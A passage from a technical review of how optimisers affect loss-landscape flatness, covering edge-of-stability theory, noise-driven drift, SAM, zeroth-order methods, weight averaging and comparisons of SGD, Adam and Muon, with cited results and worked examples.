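The δ term changes sign with every swing and averages out, but aδ² is positive on both sides. So a falls by about ηaδ² per step on average, and the curvature, roughly a², falls with it. The swings across the valley therefore also move the weights along it, towards a flatter part.

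Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this is a general property of gradient descent. Let x be the distance from the valley floor along the steepest direction, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Near the limit, each step changes them approximately as follows:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness, which determines how strongly the swings reduce the sharpness. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, the swings grow. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the bracket becomes negative and the sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below 2/η, the swings die down and the cycle begins again. If the weights stay at x² = 2α/β, the two effects balance and the sharpness stays at 2/η.

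Averaged over these cycles, gradient descent behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

minimise L(w) subject to λmax(H) ≤ 2/η

Damian and colleagues tested their equations on real training runs of two image networks and a two-layer transformer, and accurately predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path. But the theory assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it, and covers only cases where one direction at a time exceeds the limit. In real networks, several of the largest eigenvalues reach 2/η one after another, and the behaviour then looks much more chaotic.

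### Adam's limit applies to effective sharpness

Adam's running average of gradients, known as momentum, and its rescaling of each gradient entry both change the limit.

Momentum raises the limit. On the one-weight loss, the average is m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)hw, and the step is w ← w − ηm. Combining the two gives

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + β₁(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − η(1 − β₁)h wₜ

At the border between convergence and divergence, the weight flips sign at every step without changing size, so wₜ₊₁ and wₜ₋₁ both equal −wₜ. Substituting this and dividing by wₜ gives −1 = 1 + 2β₁ − η(1 − β₁)h, and therefore

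h = (2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

Setting β₁ to 0 recovers the limit of 2/η. With the usual value of 0.9, the limit is 38/η. It is much higher because gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel in the average. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives the same limit and finds that, in a one-dimensional problem, the loss spikes when training crosses it.

Because of Adam's rescaling, 38/η limits the effective sharpness, not the raw curvature. With η = 0.001, the limit is 38,000. If the typical gradient size √V̂ in the sharpest direction is 0.001, Adam multiplies the curvature there by 1,000, so the raw curvature can reach 38. If √V̂ doubles, the raw curvature can reach 76.

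Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) confirmed this with full-batch training in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*. They took V from the middle of an Adam run and retrained the network from scratch with V frozen. The effective sharpness rose to 38/η and levelled off, and the raw sharpness mostly stopped rising too. With ordinary Adam, the effective sharpness also levelled off at the predicted limit across a range of learning rates and momentum values, but the raw sharpness kept rising.

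They looked at the training runs step by step to find out why. When the effective sharpness passes the limit, the weights start to oscillate, which produces large gradients. These increase V, so Adam takes smaller steps in that direction and the effective sharpness falls back below the limit, even though the loss surface is no flatter. Training then continues into still sharper regions. At a larger learning rate, the raw sharpness also dropped after each crossing, much as it does in plain gradient descent.

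Adam's settings therefore determine how tightly its limit constrains the raw curvature. Cohen and colleagues trained an image network with Adam to a fixed training loss and found that it ended in a sharper region when the learning rate or β₂ was small. A smaller β₂ makes V adapt faster. When the two optimisers took a similar number of steps, Adam also reached sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum, although momentum with a small learning rate can end up sharper than Adam with a large one.

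Training with batches showed related behaviour. In an image network trained on ImageNet, the effective sharpness stayed below 38/η, and it was lower with smaller batches and larger learning rates. In translation transformers whose learning rate rose steadily for the first 40,000 steps, the limit fell as the rate rose, and the measured effective sharpness fell with it.

The formula does not hold for every optimiser. Čović and colleagues found that Muon's effective sharpness rose well above the corresponding limit without the loss diverging.

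### Gradient noise moves SGD towards a smaller trace

The limits described so far do not depend on gradient noise. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2021 that sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value under SGD, but that larger learning rates and smaller batches do lead to less sharp regions. Noise is another possible explanation for this effect.

If we randomly add 1 to the target of the two-weight network or subtract 1 from it on every step, the best weights on average are still those with ab = 1, but the weights never settle. If the learning rate is small, b jitters around 1/a with a variance of about η/2. The earlier calculation still applies, with the jitter in place of the swings, so a falls by about ηa × η/2 = η²a/2 per step. A noticeable change therefore takes around 1/η² steps.

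Suppose training starts at (10, 0.1) with η = 0.001. The curvature there is 100, below the stability limit of 2,000, so gradient descent without noise would stay there. With noise, theory predicts that the Hessian trace falls to about 37 after a million steps, 14 after two million and 2.1 after five million. The lowest possible value is 2, at (1, 1).

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved a general version of this. They assume that the minima form a connected surface Γ and that the covariance of the gradient noise is c times the Hessian, for some constant c. Let t be the number of steps multiplied by η². As η goes to zero, the weights follow

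dθ/dt = −(c/4) ∇_Γ tr(∇²L(θ))

where ∇_Γ is the gradient along the surface. In other words, SGD slowly performs gradient descent on the Hessian trace while staying among the minima. Earlier work had established the effect over only about 1/η^1.6 steps, during which the total movement shrinks to nothing as η does.

In the two-weight example, the drift changes only the curvature, because every minimum computes the same function. Li and colleagues also studied a regression problem in which the drift changes the predictions. Each coefficient in their model is a difference of two squares, u² − v², so the trace is roughly proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. Lowering the trace therefore favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero. If κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero, SGD with label noise needs on the order of κ ln d examples to recover them, while gradient descent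 without noise, from a large starting point, needs on the order of d.

Liu and colleagues adapted the theorem to language models. Nobody has to add artificial noise in this case, because even a perfect model cannot be certain which token comes next, and so the gradients from single examples do not vanish at the minimum. By the Bartlett identity, the covariance of these gradients equals the Hessian when the model's probabilities are correct, which makes c equal to 1. With B examples per batch, the covariance is B times smaller, so their result becomes

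dθ/dt = −(1/(4B)) ∇_Γ tr(∇²L(θ))

Doubling the batch size therefore halves the speed of the drift, and doubling the learning rate makes each step's drift four times as large. The result rests on several assumptions:

- The loss is smooth, and its minima form a smooth surface with nonzero curvature in every direction that leads off it.
- Training starts at a minimum. The theorem of Li and colleagues also allows a start from nearby.
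- The learning rate is constant and close to zero. The theorem describes a limit and does not say how small η has to be for the equation to be accurate.
- The model's probabilities match the true ones exactly, and each step uses fresh text.
- The optimiser is SGD, without Adam's rescaling or weight decay.

The requirement that the probabilities match exactly is hard to meet. Liu and colleagues met it approximately by using artificial text, and said that meeting it was computationally infeasible for real large-scale data. They also trained their models with AdamW, which the theorem does not cover.

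The measure of sharpness that SGD lowers also depends on the shape of the noise. Li and colleagues show that when the noise is equally strong in all directions, SGD lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues instead of the trace. A minimum with curvatures 10 and 10 has a smaller trace than one with curvatures 1 and 50, but a larger sum of logarithms. So the theory does not predict that noise leads to minima that are flatter by every measure.

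The learning-rate limit and the noise drift can favour different minima. The previous section compared a minimum A, with one curvature of 10 and 999 of zero, to a minimum B, with 1,000 curvatures of 1. A learning rate of 0.25 limits the largest curvature to 8, which rules out A but allows B. The noise drift lowers the trace, which is 10 at A and 1,000 at B, so it favours A.

For learning rates that are not close to zero, the two effects also interact. With the same kind of noise, a single weight with curvature h jitters around its minimum with variance

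η / (2 − ηh)

If η = 0.1, this is 0.05 for h = 1, 0.2 for h = 15 and 1 for h = 19, and it grows without bound as h approaches 20. More jitter means a stronger drift towards flatter regions, so noise starts to counteract sharpening before the sharpness reaches 2/η. Damian and colleagues hypothesise that sharpness under SGD may level off where this effect balances progressive sharpening, which would fit the lower sharpness seen with small batches.

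### Noise has a different effect with Adam

Li, Wang and Arora left Adam to future work. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, have since derived the corresponding result. With label noise, Adam lowers

tr(Diag(H)^½) = √H₁₁ + √H₂₂ + …

where H₁₁, H₂₂ and so on are the diagonal entries of the Hessian. SGD lowers the sum of the entries themselves.

The square root comes from Adam's rescaling. Near a minimum, the average gradient is almost zero, so the gradients are mostly noise. The typical size of the gradient for weight i is proportional to √Hᵢᵢ, since the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Adam divides by this size, so the drift reduces the sum of Hᵢᵢ/√Hᵢᵢ, with the denominators treated as fixed at each moment. This moves the weights in the same direction as reducing the sum of √Hᵢᵢ.

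Suppose one minimum has diagonal entries 8 and 8, and another has 16 and 1. SGD favours the first because its trace is smaller (16 against 17). Adam favours the second because its sum of square roots is smaller (5 against about 5.7). Adam can therefore reach minima with high curvature in a few weights if the others are flat. Whether this helps depends on the problem. Adam needed less data than SGD to recover a sparse solution in the kind of regression described above, but it did no better than SGD on deep matrix factorisation, where the useful solutions have low rank.

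Like the theorem for SGD, this one covers about 1/η² steps. It assumes no weight decay and requires 1 − β₂ to shrink in proportion to η², so that V changes about as slowly as the weights drift. With the common settings β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, 1 − β₂ is a thousand times η². The theorem allows any constant ratio, but one this large leaves some doubt about how accurate the limit is in practice. Momentum does not change the result.

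This seems to conflict with the finding that Adam's raw sharpness keeps rising. Li, Wen and Lyu cite earlier work which found that Adam without noise favours sharper regions when β₁ is smaller than β₂, as it usually is. Their own result describes the effect of noise over a much longer period, once the training loss is already low. Which effect is stronger in a real pretraining run probably depends on how long the run continues after the loss becomes low and how noisy its gradients are.

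### Annealing loosens the limit

Language-model pretraining usually ends with annealing, in which the learning rate falls towards zero. This weakens both effects. For SGD, the theory predicts the following changes:

| Change of setting | Stability limit on the largest eigenvalue | Noise drift per step |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate halved | 2 times higher | 4 times weaker |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 10 times higher | 100 times weaker |
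| Batch size doubled | unchanged | 2 times weaker |
| Learning rate and batch size both doubled | 2 times lower | 2 times stronger |

A higher limit makes a network sharper only if progressive sharpening continues long enough to push sharpness past the old limit. In the equations of Damian and colleagues, progressive sharpening adds only ηα per step, so it slows as the learning rate falls. The length of the annealing phase should therefore matter as well as the final learning rate, which is partly why Watts and colleagues tried shorter annealing.

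Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that learning-rate decay increases the sharpness of pretrained language models. They also cite three studies from 2025 and 2026 in which lowering the learning rate during pretraining moved models into sharper regions. In a fourth, the error from quantisation (rounding the weights to fewer bits) grew as the learning rate fell. Rounding moves every weight slightly, so one would expect a larger error at a sharper point.

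This agrees with the theory but does not confirm the mechanism. Rofin and colleagues say there is no definitive proof that large language models follow edge-of-stability dynamics, because these models train with noisy gradients and adaptive optimisers and typically see each piece of text only once. A rise in sharpness during annealing could come from the looser limit on sharpness, the weaker drift from gradient noise, or both.

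The theory is also much more useful for comparing settings of one optimiser than for comparing optimisers. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 has a limit of 20 on the raw curvature, while Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 has a limit of 38,000 on its effective sharpness. These are different quantities, so the limits do not show which optimiser will end in the flatter region.

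## What do methods that test nearby weights, such as SAM, do to flatness?

The learning rate and gradient noise affect flatness indirectly, whereas SAM is designed to reduce sharpness. It computes each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. Other methods evaluate the loss at randomly perturbed weights or average the weights from many steps. All these methods can lower curvature, but they lower different measures of it, and when they improve accuracy, flatness is not always the reason.

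### How SAM works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Ordinary training minimises the loss at the current weights. The goal of SAM is to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

The maximum equals the ordinary loss plus the worst-case sharpness defined earlier. Foret and colleagues motivated this with a theorem that, with high probability, the loss on fresh data is at most this maximum plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ².

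Finding the true maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of data.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there on the same batch, go back to w, and pass that gradient to an ordinary optimiser such as SGD or Adam.

On the one-weight loss ½hw², with w positive, SAM's uphill point is w + ρ. The gradient there is h(w + ρ) = hw + hρ, so SAM adds an extra push of hρ towards the minimum. With ρ = 0.05, this push is 0.5 when h = 10 and 0.05 when h = 1. The ordinary gradient hw shrinks as the weight nears the minimum but the extra push does not, so the weight overshoots and ends up jumping from side to side. With a learning rate of 0.01, it settles into jumping between points about 0.0026 either side of the minimum when h = 10, and about 0.00025 either side when h = 1.

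SAM needs two backpropagations per update, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Foret and colleagues allowed for this by also training the ordinary networks for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) and keeping the better of the two scores. SAM still did better, cutting the test error of a wide residual network from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They tuned ρ for each task but found 0.05 was a solid default.

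The uphill point depends on w, so the exact gradient of the loss at that point contains an extra term with second derivatives. Foret and colleagues dropped this term from SAM's update to save time. When they put it back in an initial experiment, the results got worse.

### Why the extra push leads to flatter regions

In the one-weight loss, SAM cannot reach a flatter region because the curvature is h everywhere. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the minima form a valley whose curvature varies. The weights jump back and forth across the valley, and SAM computes each gradient at a distance ρ up one of its walls. The loss there is about ½λρ², where λ is the curvature of that part of the valley. Because this loss is lower where λ is lower, the gradient also points slightly along the valley, and each step moves the weights a little towards the flatter part.

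For this network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, while SAM shrinks it by a fraction of about 2ηρ² per step. If training starts next to (10, 0.1) with η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, the curvature falls from 100 to about 37 after 200,000 steps and 2.1 after a million. The gradient noise in the previous section's example took five million steps at the same learning rate to lower the curvature that much.

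### Which sharpness does SAM reduce?

SAM's objective concerns the worst direction, but its update uses the gradient direction, and the two can differ. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, worked out which measure of sharpness each version would reduce near the minima. As the approximations given earlier suggest, minimising the highest loss at distance ρ favours a small largest eigenvalue, and minimising the average loss favours a small trace. But exactly minimising the loss at the point reached by a step uphill along the gradient would favour a small value for the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, which is not the aim of SAM.

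SAM avoids that outcome because it drops the second-derivative term. Wen and colleagues proved that full-batch SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue because the gradient gradually lines up with the steepest-curving direction. For example, with the loss ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) and η = 0.01, every step multiplies w₁ by about 0.97 once the hops along w₂ have settled at a constant size. The movement along w₁ dies out, so the gradient ends up pointing along w₂, and the uphill point SAM tests is then the worst nearby point.

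With a batch size of one, SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian instead. When a network with a single output fits an example exactly, the loss on that example curves in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of that example's Hessian is also its trace. SAM lowers this eigenvalue for one example after another, and its average over all examples is the trace of the full loss's Hessian.

The batch size can therefore reverse which minimum SAM favours. Full-batch SAM favours minimum B, which has 1,000 curvatures of 1, while SAM with a batch size of one favours minimum A, which has one curvature of 10 and 999 of zero.

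Real training uses batch sizes between one example and the full dataset, which the proofs do not cover. The losses on two batches can curve most steeply in different directions, and then no single point lines up both gradients as the proofs require. Watts and colleagues, who pretrained language models with SAM, expected their small batches to bring it close to the trace case, but that is an intuition. Foret and colleagues provide some indirect support for small batches being different. They split each batch across several processors, let each one compute its own uphill point, and report that SAM works better this way than with one shared point.

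The theory has other limits. It describes what happens over about 1/(ηρ²) steps, which is 400,000 for η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05. It assumes that the minima form a smooth surface, and it leaves out momentum, weight decay and normalisation layers. The full-batch theorem also requires ρ to be much smaller than η. In their ImageNet runs, Foret and colleagues started with a learning rate of 1.0 and ρ = 0.05, which roughly meets this condition, but the learning rate then fell while ρ stayed fixed. With η = 0.001, the same ρ is fifty times η.

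### Random perturbations and the trace

A simpler way to test nearby weights is to pick them at random. Zeroth-order optimisation does this in order to avoid backpropagation. It draws a random vector u with standard normal entries, computes the loss at two points, and estimates the gradient as

g = [L(w + σu) − L(w − σu)] / (2σ) · u

where σ sets the size of the perturbation. Because it needs no backpropagation, it saves a lot of memory. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, cite earlier work that fine-tuned a model with 30 billion weights this way on one GPU, where gradient-based methods needed eight.

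On average, g is not the gradient of L. It is the gradient of a smoothed loss, L_σ(w) = E[L(w + σu)], which is the average loss at randomly perturbed weights. To see what the smoothing adds, expand the loss around w:

L(w + σu) = L(w) + σuᵀ∇L(w) + ½σ²uᵀHu + smaller terms

Now average over u. The second term vanishes, because u is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. In the third term, uᵀHu averages to the trace, as in Hutchinson's method, because the entries of u are independent and their squares average 1:

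L_σ(w) = L(w) + ½σ² tr(H) + smaller terms

Zeroth-order optimisation therefore minimises the loss plus a penalty on the trace, although it never computes a second derivative. In the two-weight network the formula is almost exact, since

L_σ(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² + ½σ²(a² + b²) + ½σ⁴

and a² + b² is the trace. With σ = 0.1, the lowest point of the smoothed loss is at a = b ≈ 0.995, slightly off the valley floor. So the method gives up a little accuracy for flatness.

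Zhang and colleagues saw this trade-off in a larger version of the same problem, where a and b are vectors of 100 numbers. Gradient descent and the zeroth-order method with σ close to zero both left the trace almost unchanged. A larger σ lowered the trace more but left a larger error in the loss. The trace also fell when they trained linear classifiers and when they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa, though there they could only estimate it.

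The size of the penalty depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.001, a trace of 1,000 adds only 0.0005 to the loss. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the method reaches an approximately flattest minimum, but only for convex losses, which have no separate valleys. Neural network losses are not convex. The number of steps in their guarantee grows as d⁴ for d weights. The earlier *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) bounds the computation needed to find flat minima without assuming convexity. It uses a weaker, local definition, under which a minimum counts as flat if no small move along the surface of minima would lower the trace to first order.

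### Averaging the weights

Stochastic weight averaging needs no extra gradients. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) train a network most or all of the way, continue with a learning rate that is constant or repeatedly jumps back up, and average the weights collected during this phase, at most one set per epoch. They argue that SGD circles the edge of a region of good weights and rarely reaches the centre, while the average does. The averaged network often had a slightly higher training loss than the SGD network, but its loss rose more slowly in random directions and its test accuracy was higher. Ten epochs of averaging on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million labelled photographs, added 0.8 percentage points to the test accuracy of one standard residual network. Averaging could not change the curvature in a perfectly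 quadratic valley, so these gains depend on the loss being flatter in the middle of the region than at the edge.

*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared SAM with weight averaging. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, the largest eigenvalue was 673 with SGD, 265 with averaging, 237 with SAM and 117 with both. For a network that summarises computer code, it was 16.7 with Adam, 16.8 with averaging and 11.3 with SAM. Yet averaging improved this second network's test score about as much as SAM did, without lowering the largest eigenvalue.

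Across 42 tasks, these methods worsened results by less than half a point at worst and improved them by 2.6 points at best. Averaging rarely helped transformers, and SAM rarely helped networks that process graphs. On three tasks, neither method beat the ordinary optimiser. For one of these, predicting the functions of proteins, Kaddour and colleagues found that the weights with the lowest training loss were not close to those with the lowest test loss, which would make testing nearby weights on the training data of little use.

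### Can SAM help for reasons other than flatness?

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) raises the most serious objection to crediting flatness for SAM's success. It is by Wen, Li and Ma, who also identified which sharpness SAM reduces. They used a problem small enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two, so the other 28 are irrelevant. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on 100 examples, using SAM with a batch size of one, and measured sharpness by the trace.

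If the hidden units have biases, every network that fits the training data exactly has a trace of at least 4√31, or about 22.3. Two very different networks reach this minimum:

- One has a separate hidden unit for each training example. Each unit responds to its own example and nothing else, so the network outputs zero for almost all of the billion or so possible inputs. It has memorised the data.
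- The other has four active units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and gets every possible input right.

Measured by the trace, both networks are as flat as any solution can be. The bound depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the size of the labels, so it is the same whether or not a network has learnt the rule. The trace therefore cannot distinguish the two networks.

Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis for four designs that differ only slightly:

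| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Each unit rescaled by its typical size over the training data (simplified batch normalisation) | Yes | Yes |
| Each example's hidden outputs rescaled to a fixed length (simplified layer normalisation) | No | Yes |

The first row supports the usual argument for flatness. Without biases, the number of examples needed to learn the rule grows only slightly faster than input length, provided training finds a flattest solution. In the second row, minimising sharpness with SAM gave a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution generalised much worse, and test performance fell further late in training.

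The last row matters most for interpreting SAM. The theory makes the same prediction as for the network with biases, since memorising solutions are among the flattest, but SAM found solutions that generalised almost perfectly. In every experiment where Wen and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible trace, SAM came close to it. Something else about its updates must therefore have led it to solutions that generalise rather than equally flat ones that don't, and they do not know what it is. Because a normalised network can lower its trace just by making its weights larger, they repeated the experiment with a cap on the first layer's weights, and the network still generalised.

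A gain from SAM is weak evidence that flatness caused it, because SAM also changes what a network learns. In the batch-normalised network, the weights attached to the two relevant inputs had lengths of about 42.5 each, while those attached to the other 28 inputs had lengths of at most 5.7. A network that has learned to rely on the relevant inputs would probably be a good starting point for related tasks whether or not its minimum was flat.

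These are tiny networks on an artificial problem, and flatness might predict generalisation better in large ones. But even if they are atypical, they show that a training method can both minimise sharpness and improve generalisation without the first causing the second.

### SAM in pretraining image models

*When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021) is a well-known early test of whether SAM helps transfer. Chen and colleagues trained ResNets, vision transformers (ViTs) and MLP-Mixers from scratch on ImageNet, with and without SAM. ResNets are convolutional networks, which have built-in assumptions about images, for example that nearby pixels belong together. ViTs and MLP-Mixers, which cut an image into patches and mix information between them, assume much less. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained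 networks without SAM on four smaller datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flowers and pets), so any difference SAM made to transfer came from pretraining.

| Network | Largest eigenvalue, without → with SAM | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 → 42.0 | 78.5 → 79.3 | 92.6 with SAM; no comparison |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 → 20.9 | 74.6 → 79.9 | 91.5 → 93.2 |
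| Mixer-B/16 | 1,644.4 → 22.5 | 66.4 → 77.4 | 86.1 → 91.7 |

Smaller versions of the ViT and the Mixer gained 2.6 and 3.4 points after fine-tuning. In a test closer to measuring frozen-feature quality, Chen and colleagues pretrained networks to group images of the same class together, then trained only the final classification layer. SAM raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points for the larger ViT and 0.3 for the ResNet, though ImageNet was also the pretraining dataset.

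The networks pretrained with SAM learned the new tasks better, but they were also much more accurate on ImageNet before fine-tuning, and their training losses were higher (for the Mixer, 0.97 against 0.45). The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of flatness from the effect of less overfitting. Chen and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned networks on ImageNet again, so the comparison does not measure retention either.

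Some of the 73-fold drop in curvature may come from larger weights, although probably not most of it. SAM nearly doubled the overall length of the Mixer's weights, and doubling the weights that feed into a normalisation layer cuts their curvature to a quarter without changing the function.

In the same paper, strong data augmentation (training on heavily altered copies of the images) raised the ViT's accuracy to 79.6%, almost as much as SAM did. It also raised the largest eigenvalue to 1,659, more than twice the value for ordinary training, so the largest eigenvalue looks like a poor explanation of accuracy. Both methods, however, made the model flatter on average. After random noise was added to the weights, the training loss was 6.66 for the ordinary ViT, 1.23 with augmentation and 0.96 with SAM. If flatness explains these accuracy gains at all, it is flatness averaged over directions.

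SAM helped less when there was more data. When Chen and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of images, and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet, the gain from SAM was 2.3 points for the Mixer, 1.4 for the ViT and 0.3 for the ResNet, compared with 11.0, 5.3 and 0.8 when they trained on ordinary ImageNet alone. They listed this as a limitation. The smaller gains fit the idea that SAM mostly reduced overfitting, which is less of a problem when data is plentiful.

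Later work found smaller and less consistent effects. Kaddour and colleagues pretrained a small ResNet without labels, using six methods on each of two datasets, and then classified images by comparing their features from the frozen network with those of labelled examples. SAM changed accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.91 points, and on CIFAR-10 the ordinary optimiser nearly always did as well or better.

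## Do SGD, Adam and Muon end at points of different flatness?

SGD, Adam and Muon often end at points of different flatness, and the difference is sometimes large, but no ranking has held across settings. In the most direct comparison, Muon ended in a flatter region than SGD and Adam when the learning rate was constant, and in a sharper one when the learning rate fell during training. Weight decay and the choice of sharpness measure can also change the order.

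### One image network, two schedules

Čović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, starting from a heavily optimised public script that reaches 94% accuracy. They used either a constant learning rate or one that fell linearly. For each optimiser and schedule, an automated search tried between 128 and 512 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. They then trained 64 networks with the best settings for 16 epochs each and measured sharpness at the end.

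They included two versions of Muon, one that uses weight decay and one that rescales every weight matrix to a fixed length before each step. The table gives averages over the 64 networks. Raw sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the gap is training accuracy minus validation accuracy.

| Learning rate | Optimiser | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Raw sharpness | Adaptive sharpness (× 0.01) |
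|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Muon, fixed-length weights | 97 | 90 | 7 | 69 | 0.82 |
| Constant | Muon, weight decay | 98 | 90 | 8 | 58 | 0.96 |
| Constant | SGD | 87 | 80 | 7 | 62 | 2.06 |
| Constant | Adam | 91 | 87 | 4 | 134 | 1.93 |
| Falling | Muon, fixed-length weights | 100 | 94 | 6 | 45 | 0.71 |
| Falling | Muon, weight decay | 100 | 93 | 7 | 13 | 0.70 |
| Falling | SGD | 98 | 92 | 6 | 3 | 0.32 |
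| Falling | Adam | 99 | 92 | 7 | 105 | 0.56 |

At a constant learning rate, Muon's adaptive sharpness was less than half that of SGD or Adam. With a falling learning rate, it was more than twice that of SGD and about a quarter higher than that of Adam. The difference between Muon and Adam is not very certain, because sharpness varied a lot across the 64 Muon runs with weight decay (mean 0.70, standard deviation 0.28).

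Muon's adaptive sharpness barely changed between the two schedules. The order reversed because SGD's fell to about a sixth of its earlier value and Adam's to less than a third. Incomplete training may explain part of this. At a constant learning rate, the SGD networks classified only 87% of their training images correctly, so they were probably still some way from a minimum. Away from a minimum, the slope of the loss adds to any worst-case measure of sharpness. Čović and colleagues compared networks after equal numbers of epochs rather than at equal training loss, so they could not tell how much of the change came from incomplete training.

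The optimisers rank differently by raw sharpness. Adam ended at the sharpest point under both schedules. With a falling learning rate, its largest eigenvalue was eight times that of Muon with weight decay, although Adam's adaptive sharpness was lower.

All the networks ended flatter with a falling learning rate, by both measures. This is consistent with the theory that lowering the rate loosens the limit on sharpness, because a higher limit permits sharper solutions but does not require them. The runs with a falling rate also used separately tuned settings and fitted the training data better, so the schedule was not the only difference.

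### Flatness and the generalisation gap

Among networks trained with the same optimiser at a constant learning rate, sharper ones tended to have larger gaps between training and validation accuracy. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.49 for raw sharpness and between 0.45 and 0.69 for adaptive sharpness, so even adaptive sharpness accounted for only about a fifth to a half of the variation between runs. Each optimiser's 64 runs used the same settings, so these correlations concern chance differences between repeated runs. With a falling learning rate, Čović and colleagues did not find the expected correlation.

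The pattern also did not hold across optimisers. At a constant learning rate, Adam had the smallest gap, even though its raw sharpness was the highest and its adaptive sharpness was about twice Muon's. Muon had the highest validation accuracy under both schedules, although its adaptive sharpness was the lowest at the constant rate and the highest under the other schedule. So flatness is a poor explanation for Muon's accuracy on this task.

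*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) found that Hessian measures of flatness loosely predicted how well fully connected networks generalised on handwritten digits when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Adam.

### Why Muon can pass the expected stability limit

Čović and colleagues trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers on 1,600 images, using full-batch gradients. Muon's effective sharpness rose well above its expected limit without divergence. With momentum of 0.9, that limit is 3.8/η instead of 38/η, because Muon adds up past gradients without the factor 1 − β₁ that Adam uses. Adam and RMSprop (a relative of Adam without momentum) stayed close to their own limits. After the loss had converged, raw sharpness dropped rapidly with Muon but levelled off with Adam and RMSprop.

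Muon's effective sharpness can exceed the stability limit without training diverging. Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors in a 2×2 matrix, so the curvature is 1 in every direction, and the error matrix has singular values 1 and 0.01. With η = 0.1 and no momentum, the limit is 2/η = 20. Muon's rescaling divides each singular value by itself, which multiplies the small one by 100, so the effective sharpness is 100. But each Muon step changes the error along each singular direction by exactly 0.1, whatever the size of the error. The large error shrinks from 1 to 0.9, while the small one alternates between 0.01 and −0.09.

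Adam rescales its updates using an average of squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps, so one unusually small gradient has little effect. Čović and colleagues suspect that Muon's updates are badly aligned with the directions in which its effective sharpness is highest, but they did not test this.

Muon may still have a stability limit that effective sharpness does not capture. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, propose measuring curvature with the same notion of step size that the optimiser uses. Their generalised sharpness is

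S = max over ‖d‖ = 1 of dᵀHd

For gradient descent, ‖d‖ is the ordinary length of the step, and S is the largest eigenvalue. For Muon, ‖d‖ is the largest singular value of the step, since Muon makes all the singular values equal. Islamov and colleagues trained small networks with full-batch methods, including spectral gradient descent, which is the core of Muon without momentum. The generalised sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed near or slightly above that value. They estimated the sharpness by searching from many random starts, because the exact maximum is hard to find.

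*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in language models with 130 million weights, trained with Muon without momentum at four learning rates. The generalised sharpness, divided by the size of the gradient, approached 2/η while the learning rate η was constant. The curvature along the steps Muon took was much lower, and settled near the value at which a single step leaves the loss unchanged on average.

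This boundary was not an upper limit on useful learning rates. When the same group doubled the learning rate partway through training, the loss rose at first but ended lower after the usual final decay.

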